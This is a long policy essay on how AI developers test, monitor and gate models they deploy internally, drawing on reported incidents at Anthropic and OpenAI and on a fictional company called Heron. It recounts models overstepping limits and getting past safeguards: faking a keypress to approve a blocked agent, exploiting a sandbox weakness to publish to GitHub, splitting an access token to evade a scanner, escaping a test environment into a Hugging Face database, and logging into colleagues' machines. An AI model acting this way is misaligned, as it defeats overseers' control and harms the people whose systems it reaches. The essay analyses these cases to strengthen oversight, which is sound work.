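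Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a wiki about the document. That was 42 days later, which fits the "at least six weeks" of internal availability given in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Its monitoring also detected rarer workarounds. In one case, an earlier version of the model tried to start a second agent with permission checks switched off. When a control blocked this, the model started the second agent with normal permissions and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve that agent's command.

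None of the most worrying behaviour showed up during the 24-hour review, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to staff. It gives several reasons: the automated auditor struggles to fake the very long sessions in which the behaviour occurred, a small testing group can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and with only a day, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank commentary, calls the review an important and overlooked detail and points to the same weakness.

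The behaviour was also very rare. Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 responses on the right kind of task for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, and at a rate of exactly 1 in 500,000 they would need about 1.5 million.

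Nearly all of the significant incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and believes the final version is much better. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the system card are for that final version, which is the one outsiders first got. Those results don't show how the earlier versions behaved while Anthropic's staff were already relying on them.

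The review was still worth doing, and Anthropic plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier checkpoints and more tests inside the tools that staff use. But Anthropic calls it a coarse check on the most acute misalignment risks, and it was much shorter than a typical bottleneck assessment. A company that ran only this review could still give its staff a model whose biology or cyberattack skills nobody had properly measured.

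### Letting people in by stages

Since tests before first use will miss rare failures, it makes sense to start with a few users. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 responses. Ten engineers who each get 100 responses a day would together see this about once in ten days, while 400 engineers would see it about four times a day. A small pilot limits the damage but takes longer to reveal the problem. The company should therefore decide how much use it needs to observe before it lets more people in, rather than set a fixed number of days in which hardly anyone might use the model.

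The Frontier Model Forum says developers may begin limited deployments before testing is finished if early results suggest minimal risk. If a model is much more capable than its predecessors, developers may restrict it to essential teams until safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a limited deployment of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring and found that it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught.

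In one case, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to keep it off outside systems, then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries.

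In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token (a kind of password) in its code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran. The Indian Express reported that the model did not explicitly mention its attempts to gain access, but OpenAI writes that the model explained the trick in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Checking each action separately could still miss the plan.

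OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added monitoring that follows a whole session. To test the new monitoring, staff replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. One missed case seems more serious than that: the model logged into other machines under its user's account and tried to log into colleagues' machines, for no good reason.

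OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards for several weeks. It sees the episode as support for gradual deployment. This is partly right, because OpenAI found the problems while access was still limited and could stop using the model. But it could not take back what the model had published. The Forum notes that being able to reverse a deployment helps mainly with risks that grow steadily, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

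A model can learn to avoid the particular failures in tests built from past incidents without becoming safer in general. OpenAI says doing better on the new tests did lead to safer behaviour in real use, though its post gives no figures. Replays are also imperfect evidence because the model may not attempt the same bad action twice. A company could make such tests more convincing by keeping some incidents out of training and using them only for testing.

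### OpenAI's three stages

In a November 2026 post, OpenAI described safety reviews between stages. The review before internal deployment is especially important because reviewers have to predict how a model will behave with access it has never had. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to much more of the internet, as well as Slack and the company's code and infrastructure.

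A review at the end of the research stage also comes too late for anything that happens during training. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access by using a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Requiring safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, as OpenAI has called for, would fill this gap. OpenAI says the documents would ideally be full safety cases, meaning structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks, but it treats these as a goal to work towards.

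Reviews that happen when a model moves between stages don't help much if the model stays in one stage. If OpenAI uses a model internally for a year and never releases it, the model never reaches the review for external deployment, no matter how much staff change it. The company needs other triggers for retesting such a model.

### What should trigger another test

Developers already use several triggers. The Frontier Model Forum says that many may decide in advance that a certain gain in performance, or a certain period of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the model seems far from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's old policy used both a fourfold increase in effective compute and a six-month limit. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at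 least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This list of changes is useful, but OpenAI can revise a report without running new tests.

| Trigger | When to retest | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute has grown by a set multiple | Large new training runs | Cheap fine-tuning that makes a big difference |
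| Elapsed time | A set number of months has passed | Forgotten models, and better prompting methods | Anything that happens between two dates |
| Benchmark gains | A score has risen by a set margin | Unexpected jumps in ability | Skills outside the benchmark |
| New tools | The model can read, change or start something new | More dangerous uses of the same weights | Improvements in the weights themselves |
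| More inference compute | The model can run for longer or make more attempts | Persistence, and problems that emerge slowly | New permissions |
| Wider access | A new group of people can use the model | Misuse, and unfamiliar kinds of work | One small team giving the model riskier work |

Inference compute, the computing a model uses while it runs, is the easiest of these to overlook because staff can increase it without changing the weights or adding a tool. OpenAI's long-horizon model needed an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox, so a 30-minute test would have missed it. A company could require a new test before anyone runs a model for much longer than its longest test session.

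The company should use all six, since each has weaknesses that another makes up for, but it need not repeat every test each time. If engineers give a model permission to start training runs, evaluators should test it for sabotage with that permission in place. Repeating a biology quiz at that point would add little, but the quiz is much more useful after the model has been trained on new biology data. In most cases, evaluators can start with automated tests that take little effort to run and go further only if the results are surprising.

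Maheshwari and colleagues want a company to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why the model is safe to deploy. This complements the numerical triggers well, because somebody has to make that argument when use begins. Whether a report is required still depends on what the company considers "substantially" more capable.

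### Small updates that add up

A retesting trigger based on capability gains can fail completely if the company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the company retests a model when the length of task the model can complete rises by 10%, and each update raises that length by 2%. Staff would see a 2% gain each time and never retest, even after 50 updates, when the model could complete tasks about 2.7 times as long (1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.69).

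If staff compare each version with the last one that they evaluated, the gains accumulate:

- After four updates, the increase is 8.2% (1.02⁴ ≈ 1.082), so they carry on.
- After five, it is 10.4% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104), so they retest.

The company also has to be strict about which tests count as an evaluation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework pairs automated tests for frequent updates with more in-depth reviews. If a quick automated test after every update counted as an evaluation, each version would become the new baseline, and staff would again be comparing each version only with the one before it. Only a full evaluation should reset the baseline, and only for the risks it covered. For example, if a model was thoroughly tested for cyberattack risk in May but last tested for biology risk in January, staff should still measure its gains in biology against the January version.

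A 2% change can also be smaller than the error in the test, so staff may miss the effect of a single update. They are more likely to detect the combined effect of five updates.

A percentage improvement on a benchmark can't serve as the trigger for retesting once a model nears the maximum score. A model that scores 92%, for example, can't improve by 10%, because that would take it to 101%. At that point, the company needs a harder test or a different trigger. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling on many of its most objective tests, which left the company relying more on trends and staff impressions.

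### What a delay costs

Suppose the length of task a company's best internal model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months. After *t* months, that length will have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), which is about 1.27 after six weeks (1.38 months) and 1.68 after three months. If the company last evaluated a model that could complete a ten-hour task, its best model would be able to complete tasks of about 12.7 hours six weeks later and 16.8 hours after three months.

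These figures assume steady doubling every four months. If doubling took seven months, the factors would be about 1.15 and 1.35. Progress can also come in jumps, and a company may get several months' worth on the day it finishes training a new model. Mythos Preview's gains, for example, were above the trend Anthropic had seen before. The calculation applies to the company's best model at the time. An unchanged model does not get stronger while it waits for a test, but the danger grows as staff give it more work and more access.

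The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a company loses by testing first. If it holds each new model back for two weeks to finish a bottleneck assessment, the longest tasks its staff's models can complete will be about 8% shorter than they would be without the delay. That might matter to a company in close competition, but it is small compared with the 68% by which its best model's task length could grow between quarterly evaluations.

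### When one model's results can stand in for another's

Few companies have the resources to run every test on every checkpoint and fine-tuned variant, and they don't need to. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer can compare models instead. The developer can usually accept a new model that scores consistently below one it has already judged safe without safeguards. It can also accept a model about as capable as one it has made safe with particular safeguards, as long as it applies similar safeguards to the new model. Models used inside a company often don't meet this last condition. For example, a public model may be safe because of its filters, while an equally capable internal version may run without them.

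For the comparison to be fair, evaluators should use the same prompting methods on both models, test them at similar stages of development, and check that the test questions were not in either model's training data. They also need to look for new kinds of ability, since a model that can guide someone through laboratory work from a video might be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it scores lower on written questions. A company can rely less on comparison the closer a model is to a capability threshold, because a small gain on a benchmark could then matter a great deal.

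Nearby checkpoints have much in common, so a developer might reuse one checkpoint's test results for another. Some developers are exploring ways to evaluate one checkpoint in full and then use automated measures to confirm that later versions haven't changed too much. The Forum says that these methods are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative estimates of how much a model might have changed. It is safer to assume that a worrying result still applies to later versions than to assume that a reassuring one does, because later versions might learn to do what an early checkpoint couldn't. If an early checkpoint can plan a serious cyberattack, for example, the company should assume that later versions can too until it has tested them.

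The case for reusing test results from another model or version is much weaker for behaviour. Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of how it made decisions. The danger came from its greater abilities and the new kinds of work that staff could give it. A good alignment result for Opus 4.6 would therefore have helped little in predicting what Mythos Preview would do with harder work. Results for the final Mythos Preview would have been just as unreliable a guide to the earlier versions, which behaved worse.

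When evaluators tested the final version of the fictional model Heron, a researcher was already running an agent on checkpoint 7, which hadn't been tested. If the evaluators had worked hard at elicitation and found that the final version couldn't help with biological weapons, the company could reasonably assume that checkpoint 7 couldn't either, since it had less training. But the later training might have corrected faults that made checkpoint 7 less trustworthy, so the company would have to test the agent's behaviour separately, with the agent's own tools and permissions.

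When a company records a reused result, it should add an expiry date. The Forum suggests limiting how long results stay valid because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The company should also compare every new model with one that was itself fully evaluated. If it accepts model B because B resembles A, and then C because C resembles B, the small differences can add up, just as the 2% updates did.

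## Making safeguards apply wherever the model runs

A company can test a model thoroughly, find that it has crossed a capability threshold, and still let people inside run it without the matching safeguards. This can happen because the test result applies to the model's weights, which are the same everywhere, while most safeguards apply to a single route, meaning one way of sending requests to the model, such as the public app, a coding tool for staff, or the website where contractors rate answers.

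A route can lack a safeguard because the company's policy requires it only for external deployment, because nobody connected the safeguard to a route the policy covers, or because staff removed it on purpose to test the model. Each of these causes came to light at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, and each needs a different fix.

### Rules that stop at external deployment

The systems subject to testing under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include "significant agents deployed only internally", provided they substantially advance the capability frontier. For models that reach the High threshold, the framework lists different safeguards for different risks.

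| Risk | Protecting the weights | Before outsiders use it | For internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment, if the deployment is "large-scale" |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as High for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI could have completed its evaluation, followed its policy's wording for biology, and still let its whole staff use the model without the misuse safeguards that customers face.

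Cybersecurity is the exception, because the framework lists a safeguard for internal use at the High threshold, although OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute mentioned only the Critical threshold. The framework's line about the High safeguard led to a public dispute.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The framework requires them for large-scale internal deployment, so the complaint is in effect about OpenAI's own use of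 the model.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion.

The two sides largely agree on what safeguards were in place, but they dispute whether the framework required a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which OpenAI sets out why its protections are sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, but only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for such a report.

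OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the safeguards has no such condition. Still, one could reasonably argue that a safeguard is only needed where its risk exists.

Another part of the framework makes this reading harder to accept. It lists claims OpenAI might make in a Safeguards Report about a misaligned model, including that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. That suggests OpenAI should have argued the point in a report and had its Safety Advisory Group assess the evidence, rather than skipping the report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The critics seem to have the better reading, though a court might disagree.

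The evidence about autonomy was mixed too. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, which supports OpenAI's case. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy.

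Apollo Research also tested the model's ability to sabotage AI research. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, though its rate of covert deception stayed low. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. But Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage in short tasks, so the score doesn't show that it could hide sabotage from OpenAI's staff over weeks of real work.

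California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in a future version of the framework, but nine months later it had apparently not published one.

### The contractor platforms

Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Contractors and others with access generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's coverage of Anthropic's August risk report. Most of the roughly 50,000 people with access could hold open-ended conversations.

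The cause was a flag, a setting attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations reached none of the company's review systems. Staff could find the problem only by going back to the raw transcripts. With working logs, the broken filter might have lasted only days or weeks.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out the kind of person the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, perhaps as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack a model to find its weaknesses.

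Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 came from elsewhere, and staff read all of them.

Staff also read 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

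This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers, who had the best excuse for asking about weapons and held the job Anthropic thought an attacker could get. Suppose five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were real attempts at misuse. If Anthropic drew its 30 at random from that group, it had about a 66% chance of missing all five. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest amount of work for a company of its size.

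Anthropic's first risk report, in February, did not cover the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says that finding this gap makes it think similar gaps are more likely.

In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and ran models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

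Turning on the classifiers for the feedback platforms protects those platforms but not the next one somebody builds. A more durable fix is to run the classifiers on the servers that host the model, so that they check every request that doesn't carry a valid exemption. The setting that turns off a classifier should not affect logging. Each week, the company can then send a harmless request designed to trigger the classifiers through every route to the model, and check that the system both blocks and logs it. This test would have exposed the gap on the feedback platforms in May 2025.

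### Models without guardrails at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cyberattack skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both ran without their usual guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test.

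Removing the guardrails made sense for a test of ability, but it left OpenAI relying on the test environment to contain the models. In a multistate letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that it had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

Anthropic had a similar weakness. After its models reached real systems from an outside firm's test environment, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had built up its monitoring of how staff used its models but had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by other organisations. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

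The state laws may not help much here. In a post quoted by Transformer, Mackenzie Arnold argued that the Hugging Face break-in seemingly would not count as a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access, which stopped a large amount of internal work. It later restored a narrower way of running code and assessed individual jobs before they could resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

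The strictest requirements applied to Astra. Some Astra training and testing met the new standards in August, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI accepted these delays to its own research and moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it added all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring works in stages:

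1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
2. If they detect a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
4. If the alert is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

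The last step is well designed because the work pauses when OpenAI's reviewers are unsure about an alert. This partly avoids a problem Anthropic found in its own training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. OpenAI's reviewers could still make that mistake.

Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could keep going for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the attack. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring, its security team was alerted about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after the incident, so the replay is a weak test of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

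The September incident, in which a model in training reached the live internet, is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. An agent can publish a secret or delete data in much less than 15 minutes, so alerts are a poor substitute for blocking the few irreversible actions.

The monitoring would add an estimated 20% to the computing used for the work it covers. If the company monitored half of its computing for running models, for example, the total would rise by 10%. That is a substantial increase, and it gives managers a reason not to monitor routes that look harmless.

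### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its evaluations for cyberattack skills and built a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, some of which were still paused at the end of August. Blocking is better than only alerting someone when an action does its damage immediately, as long as the classifier recognises the action.

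Elsewhere, Anthropic relies more on offline monitoring, which examines a model's actions after they happen. In August it extended this to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It also runs its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or with classifiers that check their actions, and it automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. These controls act on the company's internal system for running models, which is the right place for them because, under the old arrangement, an engineer with an outdated settings file could start an unprotected agent without meaning to.

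### What each company's wording leaves out

Both companies have widened their monitoring, but their descriptions still have limits.

| Company and date | What the company says it covers | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | All internal Codex use through "standard scaffolds", the usual software that connects the model to its tools | Staff who build their own set-up; internal use outside Codex |
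| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above; all Astra use with tools; high-risk internal deployments | Weaker models; ordinary internal use of other models, if OpenAI does not class it as high-risk; text-only use |
| OpenAI, after the September incident | All frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations; internal Codex use | Internal use outside Codex; models that OpenAI does not class as frontier |
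| Anthropic, August 2026 | Offline monitoring of "most other" internal agentic use of frontier models | The remaining agentic use; text-only use; older models |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Controls, still being built, against accidental use of weaker protections | Employees who remove protections deliberately |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Conditions for outside organisations that test unreleased models with fewer cyber safeguards | Partners using the released Mythos 5, for whom it was writing separate rules |

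The companies may monitor more than they have described, and a short public statement is bound to omit things, but some of these omissions matter. For example, most of the wording in the table would not cover the answer grader at Heron's fictional company, because the grader has no tools and isn't an agent. Contractor conversations would mostly be excluded for the same reason.

The limit to "standard scaffolds" is also awkward, because an engineer who finds the standard scaffold too restrictive may well write their own, and that engineer's work is probably more unusual than average and more worth monitoring.

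The word "accidentally" leaves out malicious insiders. A warning is enough to stop an accident, but to stop a deliberate attempt, the system has to refuse the request unless someone else has approved it.

### The same safeguards everywhere, or exemptions

These failures are a reason to require identical safeguards on every route. That rule would be simple to check, and nobody could extend an internal setting to 50,000 contractors if no such setting existed. At least logging and access control should be universal, because hardly any legitimate work requires going without them.

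Refusals and blocking filters differ from other safeguards because they can hide what a model can do in a safety test. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or held back on 30% of the questions, so its score understated its ability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This works for a quiz but works poorly for a long simulated attack, because if a model refuses at the second step, testers can't tell whether it could have completed the tenth.

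Filters also block a lot of harmless work. When OpenAI tested its cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only about 24% of the responses it flagged belonged to the restricted categories. Such a filter would often interrupt a company's own security researchers. Many would look for a way around it, and the company might then know less about what they were doing.

Some safety research requires a model that behaves badly. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat, or had already cheated, to learn whether this would make it more dangerous. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the attacks did not affect real systems. Ordinary safeguards would have prevented researchers from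 seeing this behaviour.

Exemptions are necessary, but they should be narrow. "Research use" is too broad a category to determine which safeguards to remove, because different tests need different safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the cybersecurity filter on, because it wanted to know whether the filter worked. In about ten hours, the institute found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past the protections. An evaluator measuring raw ability needs the filter off, but doesn't need to turn off the logs or connect the model to the internet.

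### What an exemption needs

An exemption should begin by stating its purpose precisely enough that people can tell what it doesn't cover. "Measure whether the helpful-only model can assist with biological weapons" is precise enough, but "internal use", the purpose of Anthropic's flag, could describe nearly anything a company does. The purpose also determines which safeguards to remove, and the rest should stay on.

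The access route should have a list of the people who may use it. Each person should have a separate credential, so that a stolen key doesn't open the route to everyone. Someone outside the project should approve the list, so that project members can't approve their own access.

Temporary settings tend to become permanent if they have no expiry date. If Anthropic's flag had needed renewal every 30 days, somebody would have had to justify it about eleven times before April 2026. Some of those renewals would have been careless, but one person asking why contractors were on the list would have been enough to catch the problem. Safeguards should come back on automatically when an exemption expires, because a reminder email isn't enough.

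Logging has to continue throughout, and the exempted users must not be able to switch it off or edit the logs. Logs of dangerous biology conversations are sensitive, so the company may need to limit who can read them, but it should still keep them.

At Heron's company, the exemption for hazard testing might look like this:

| | Heron helpful-only |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure help with biological weapons and cyberattacks |
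| Users | Six named evaluators |
| Safeguards removed | Refusal training and content filters |
| Safeguards kept | Sealed machine, access list, full logging |
| Starts | 16 March |
| Expires | 15 April |

The data team used this model as the teacher for its answer grader. Under the exemption, the system would have rejected the team's requests, because the exemption didn't name anyone on the team as a user or cover training a grader. The team would have had to apply for its own exemption, so somebody would have considered the risk of a lenient grader before the team built one.

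These four conditions are enough for a model that only answers questions, but not for an agent. OpenAI's test in July had a clear purpose, and even with a list of evaluators, an expiry date and perfect logs, the models could still have reached Hugging Face. If an exemption removes the safeguards that would stop a model from attacking real systems, it also has to specify what will contain the model instead.

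Anthropic now asks outside testers for much of this. By default, their test environments must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the task is solvable, because a model is more likely to look for targets elsewhere if its task is impossible. The instructions should tell the model what it must not touch, and a monitor given those limits should alert a person and end the run if the model crosses them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

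## Checking the records for models and uses that were missed

A company can test every model on its register, put the right safeguards on each, and still be running a model that nobody registered. To find such models, someone has to compare the register with records the company keeps for other reasons, because a team that forgot to register a model, or chose not to, will usually have left traces in them.

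### Comparing the register with other records

The best records for this purpose are ones that machines write automatically and that a model's owner can't edit.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs | Unregistered training runs and long-running agents | Work on machines outside the main job system |
| Stored weights | Checkpoints, copies and fine-tuned variants | Copies on a partner's servers |
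| Inference logs, which record calls to a running model | Which models are doing work, how much, and for whom | Calls made with logging switched off |
| Access grants | People and programs that could use a model, even if they haven't yet | Shared or stolen credentials |

The comparison goes like this:

1. Give each set of weights a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters the weights. Names are less reliable, since "heron-latest" might mean a different model every week.
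2. List every fingerprint that appears in any of the four records over the past month.
3. Match each fingerprint to a model in the register, and each job or credential to a registered use.
4. Investigate whatever doesn't match, in both directions.

If a model's weights are in storage but the model has no register entry, it was missed. When a registered model shows no activity in the logs, that may only mean that staff have stopped using it, but it can also mean that they are using it somewhere that isn't logged, so it is worth calling the owner.

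At Heron's fictional company, the researcher switched an agent from checkpoint 7 to the final model in May. If the researcher forgot to open a new use record, the inference logs would still show a new fingerprint under the same credential. The answer grader would also be noticeable in the logs, which would show a great many calls from a program and none from a person.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned security measures that would produce much of this evidence. The list included automated scans to inventory software, a central store for security logs, and temporary access to model weights that an employee must justify and a colleague must approve. Anthropic called the plans non-binding and designed them to prevent theft, but a record of who opened which weights is equally useful for finding a model that nobody has tested.

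A company can also estimate how many models are missing from all its records, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a scan of stored weights finds 40 models and the inference logs show 45, with 36 in both. The scan found 36 of the 45 models in the logs, or 80%. If it found 80% of all models, there must be about 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). The company has seen 49 different models (40 + 45 − 36), so about one is probably missing from both lists.

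This works only if the two records miss different models. The storage scan and the logs may both miss the models of a research group that has its own machines, and the estimate will then be too low, perhaps by a lot.

### A gate that refuses to run untested models

Comparing records finds a missed model only after someone has started using it. To prevent such use, a company can build a gate into the software that loads models onto its servers. When somebody asks to run a model, the gate looks up the model's fingerprint and intended use, and refuses the request unless it finds a current evaluation record that covers the requested tools and permissions. The gate should also make long-running agents renew their permission, say every week. Otherwise an agent that started the day before its evaluation expired could keep running for months.

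In 2024, Anthropic planned to apply the same idea to staff computers, which would run only software it had approved. In April 2026, it did something similar for training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Anthropic says its staff had been producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before entering another training run. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. This is decent evidence that requiring a check before use catches faults that would otherwise be missed. But human reviewers wrongly overruled some of the warnings, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

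A gate for models would have the same weakness, because it needs exceptions. Evaluators have to run a model before it has an evaluation record, so the gate needs a special permission for testing, and people with deadlines will be tempted to ask for it. If managers approve 20 exceptions a month and each lasts 90 days, about 60 will be in force at any time. A company that reports how many models passed the gate should therefore also report how many exceptions are open and how old they are.

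Separate research clusters are harder to deal with. Researchers who have the weights and their own machines can bypass the gate by loading a model with their own software. The company could encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to machines that enforce the check. It could also reduce researchers' need to hold the weights by providing research tools that don't require direct access to them, which Anthropic's 2024 list included. Some work, such as studying a model's internal activity, still needs that access. The company will probably have to leave a few clusters outside the gate, list them as known gaps, and compare their records more often.

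### Evaluations that pass the gate but shouldn't

A gate can check that an evaluation record exists and is recent, but not that the evaluation was any good. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy, published in October 2024, is a good example. The round of evaluations that it finished three days late is the best-known lapse. Anthropic also found that:

- some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts;
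- the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned, which was meant to leave room for models to grow;
- evaluators had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they thought better, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.

An automatic gate would have caught the late evaluations, which mattered least. The weak elicitation could have mattered much more. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, while one who allows ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The gate would pass both evaluations because both evaluators would file a complete record on time.

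Anthropic judged that the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low and that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It said it was now tracking gaps in elicitation systematically and needed a better process for tracking compliance with its policy. It deserves credit for publishing the findings, though it was judging its own lapses. A gate could require each record to list the elicitation methods used, but someone with the right expertise would still have to read the list.

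### Three ways to measure coverage

By the following spring, Heron's company has 50 internal models and has evaluated 45 of them. The other five are the newest, and staff like them. Those five models produce 30% of the text and code that models generate inside the company, and 55% of the output of agents that can change real systems.

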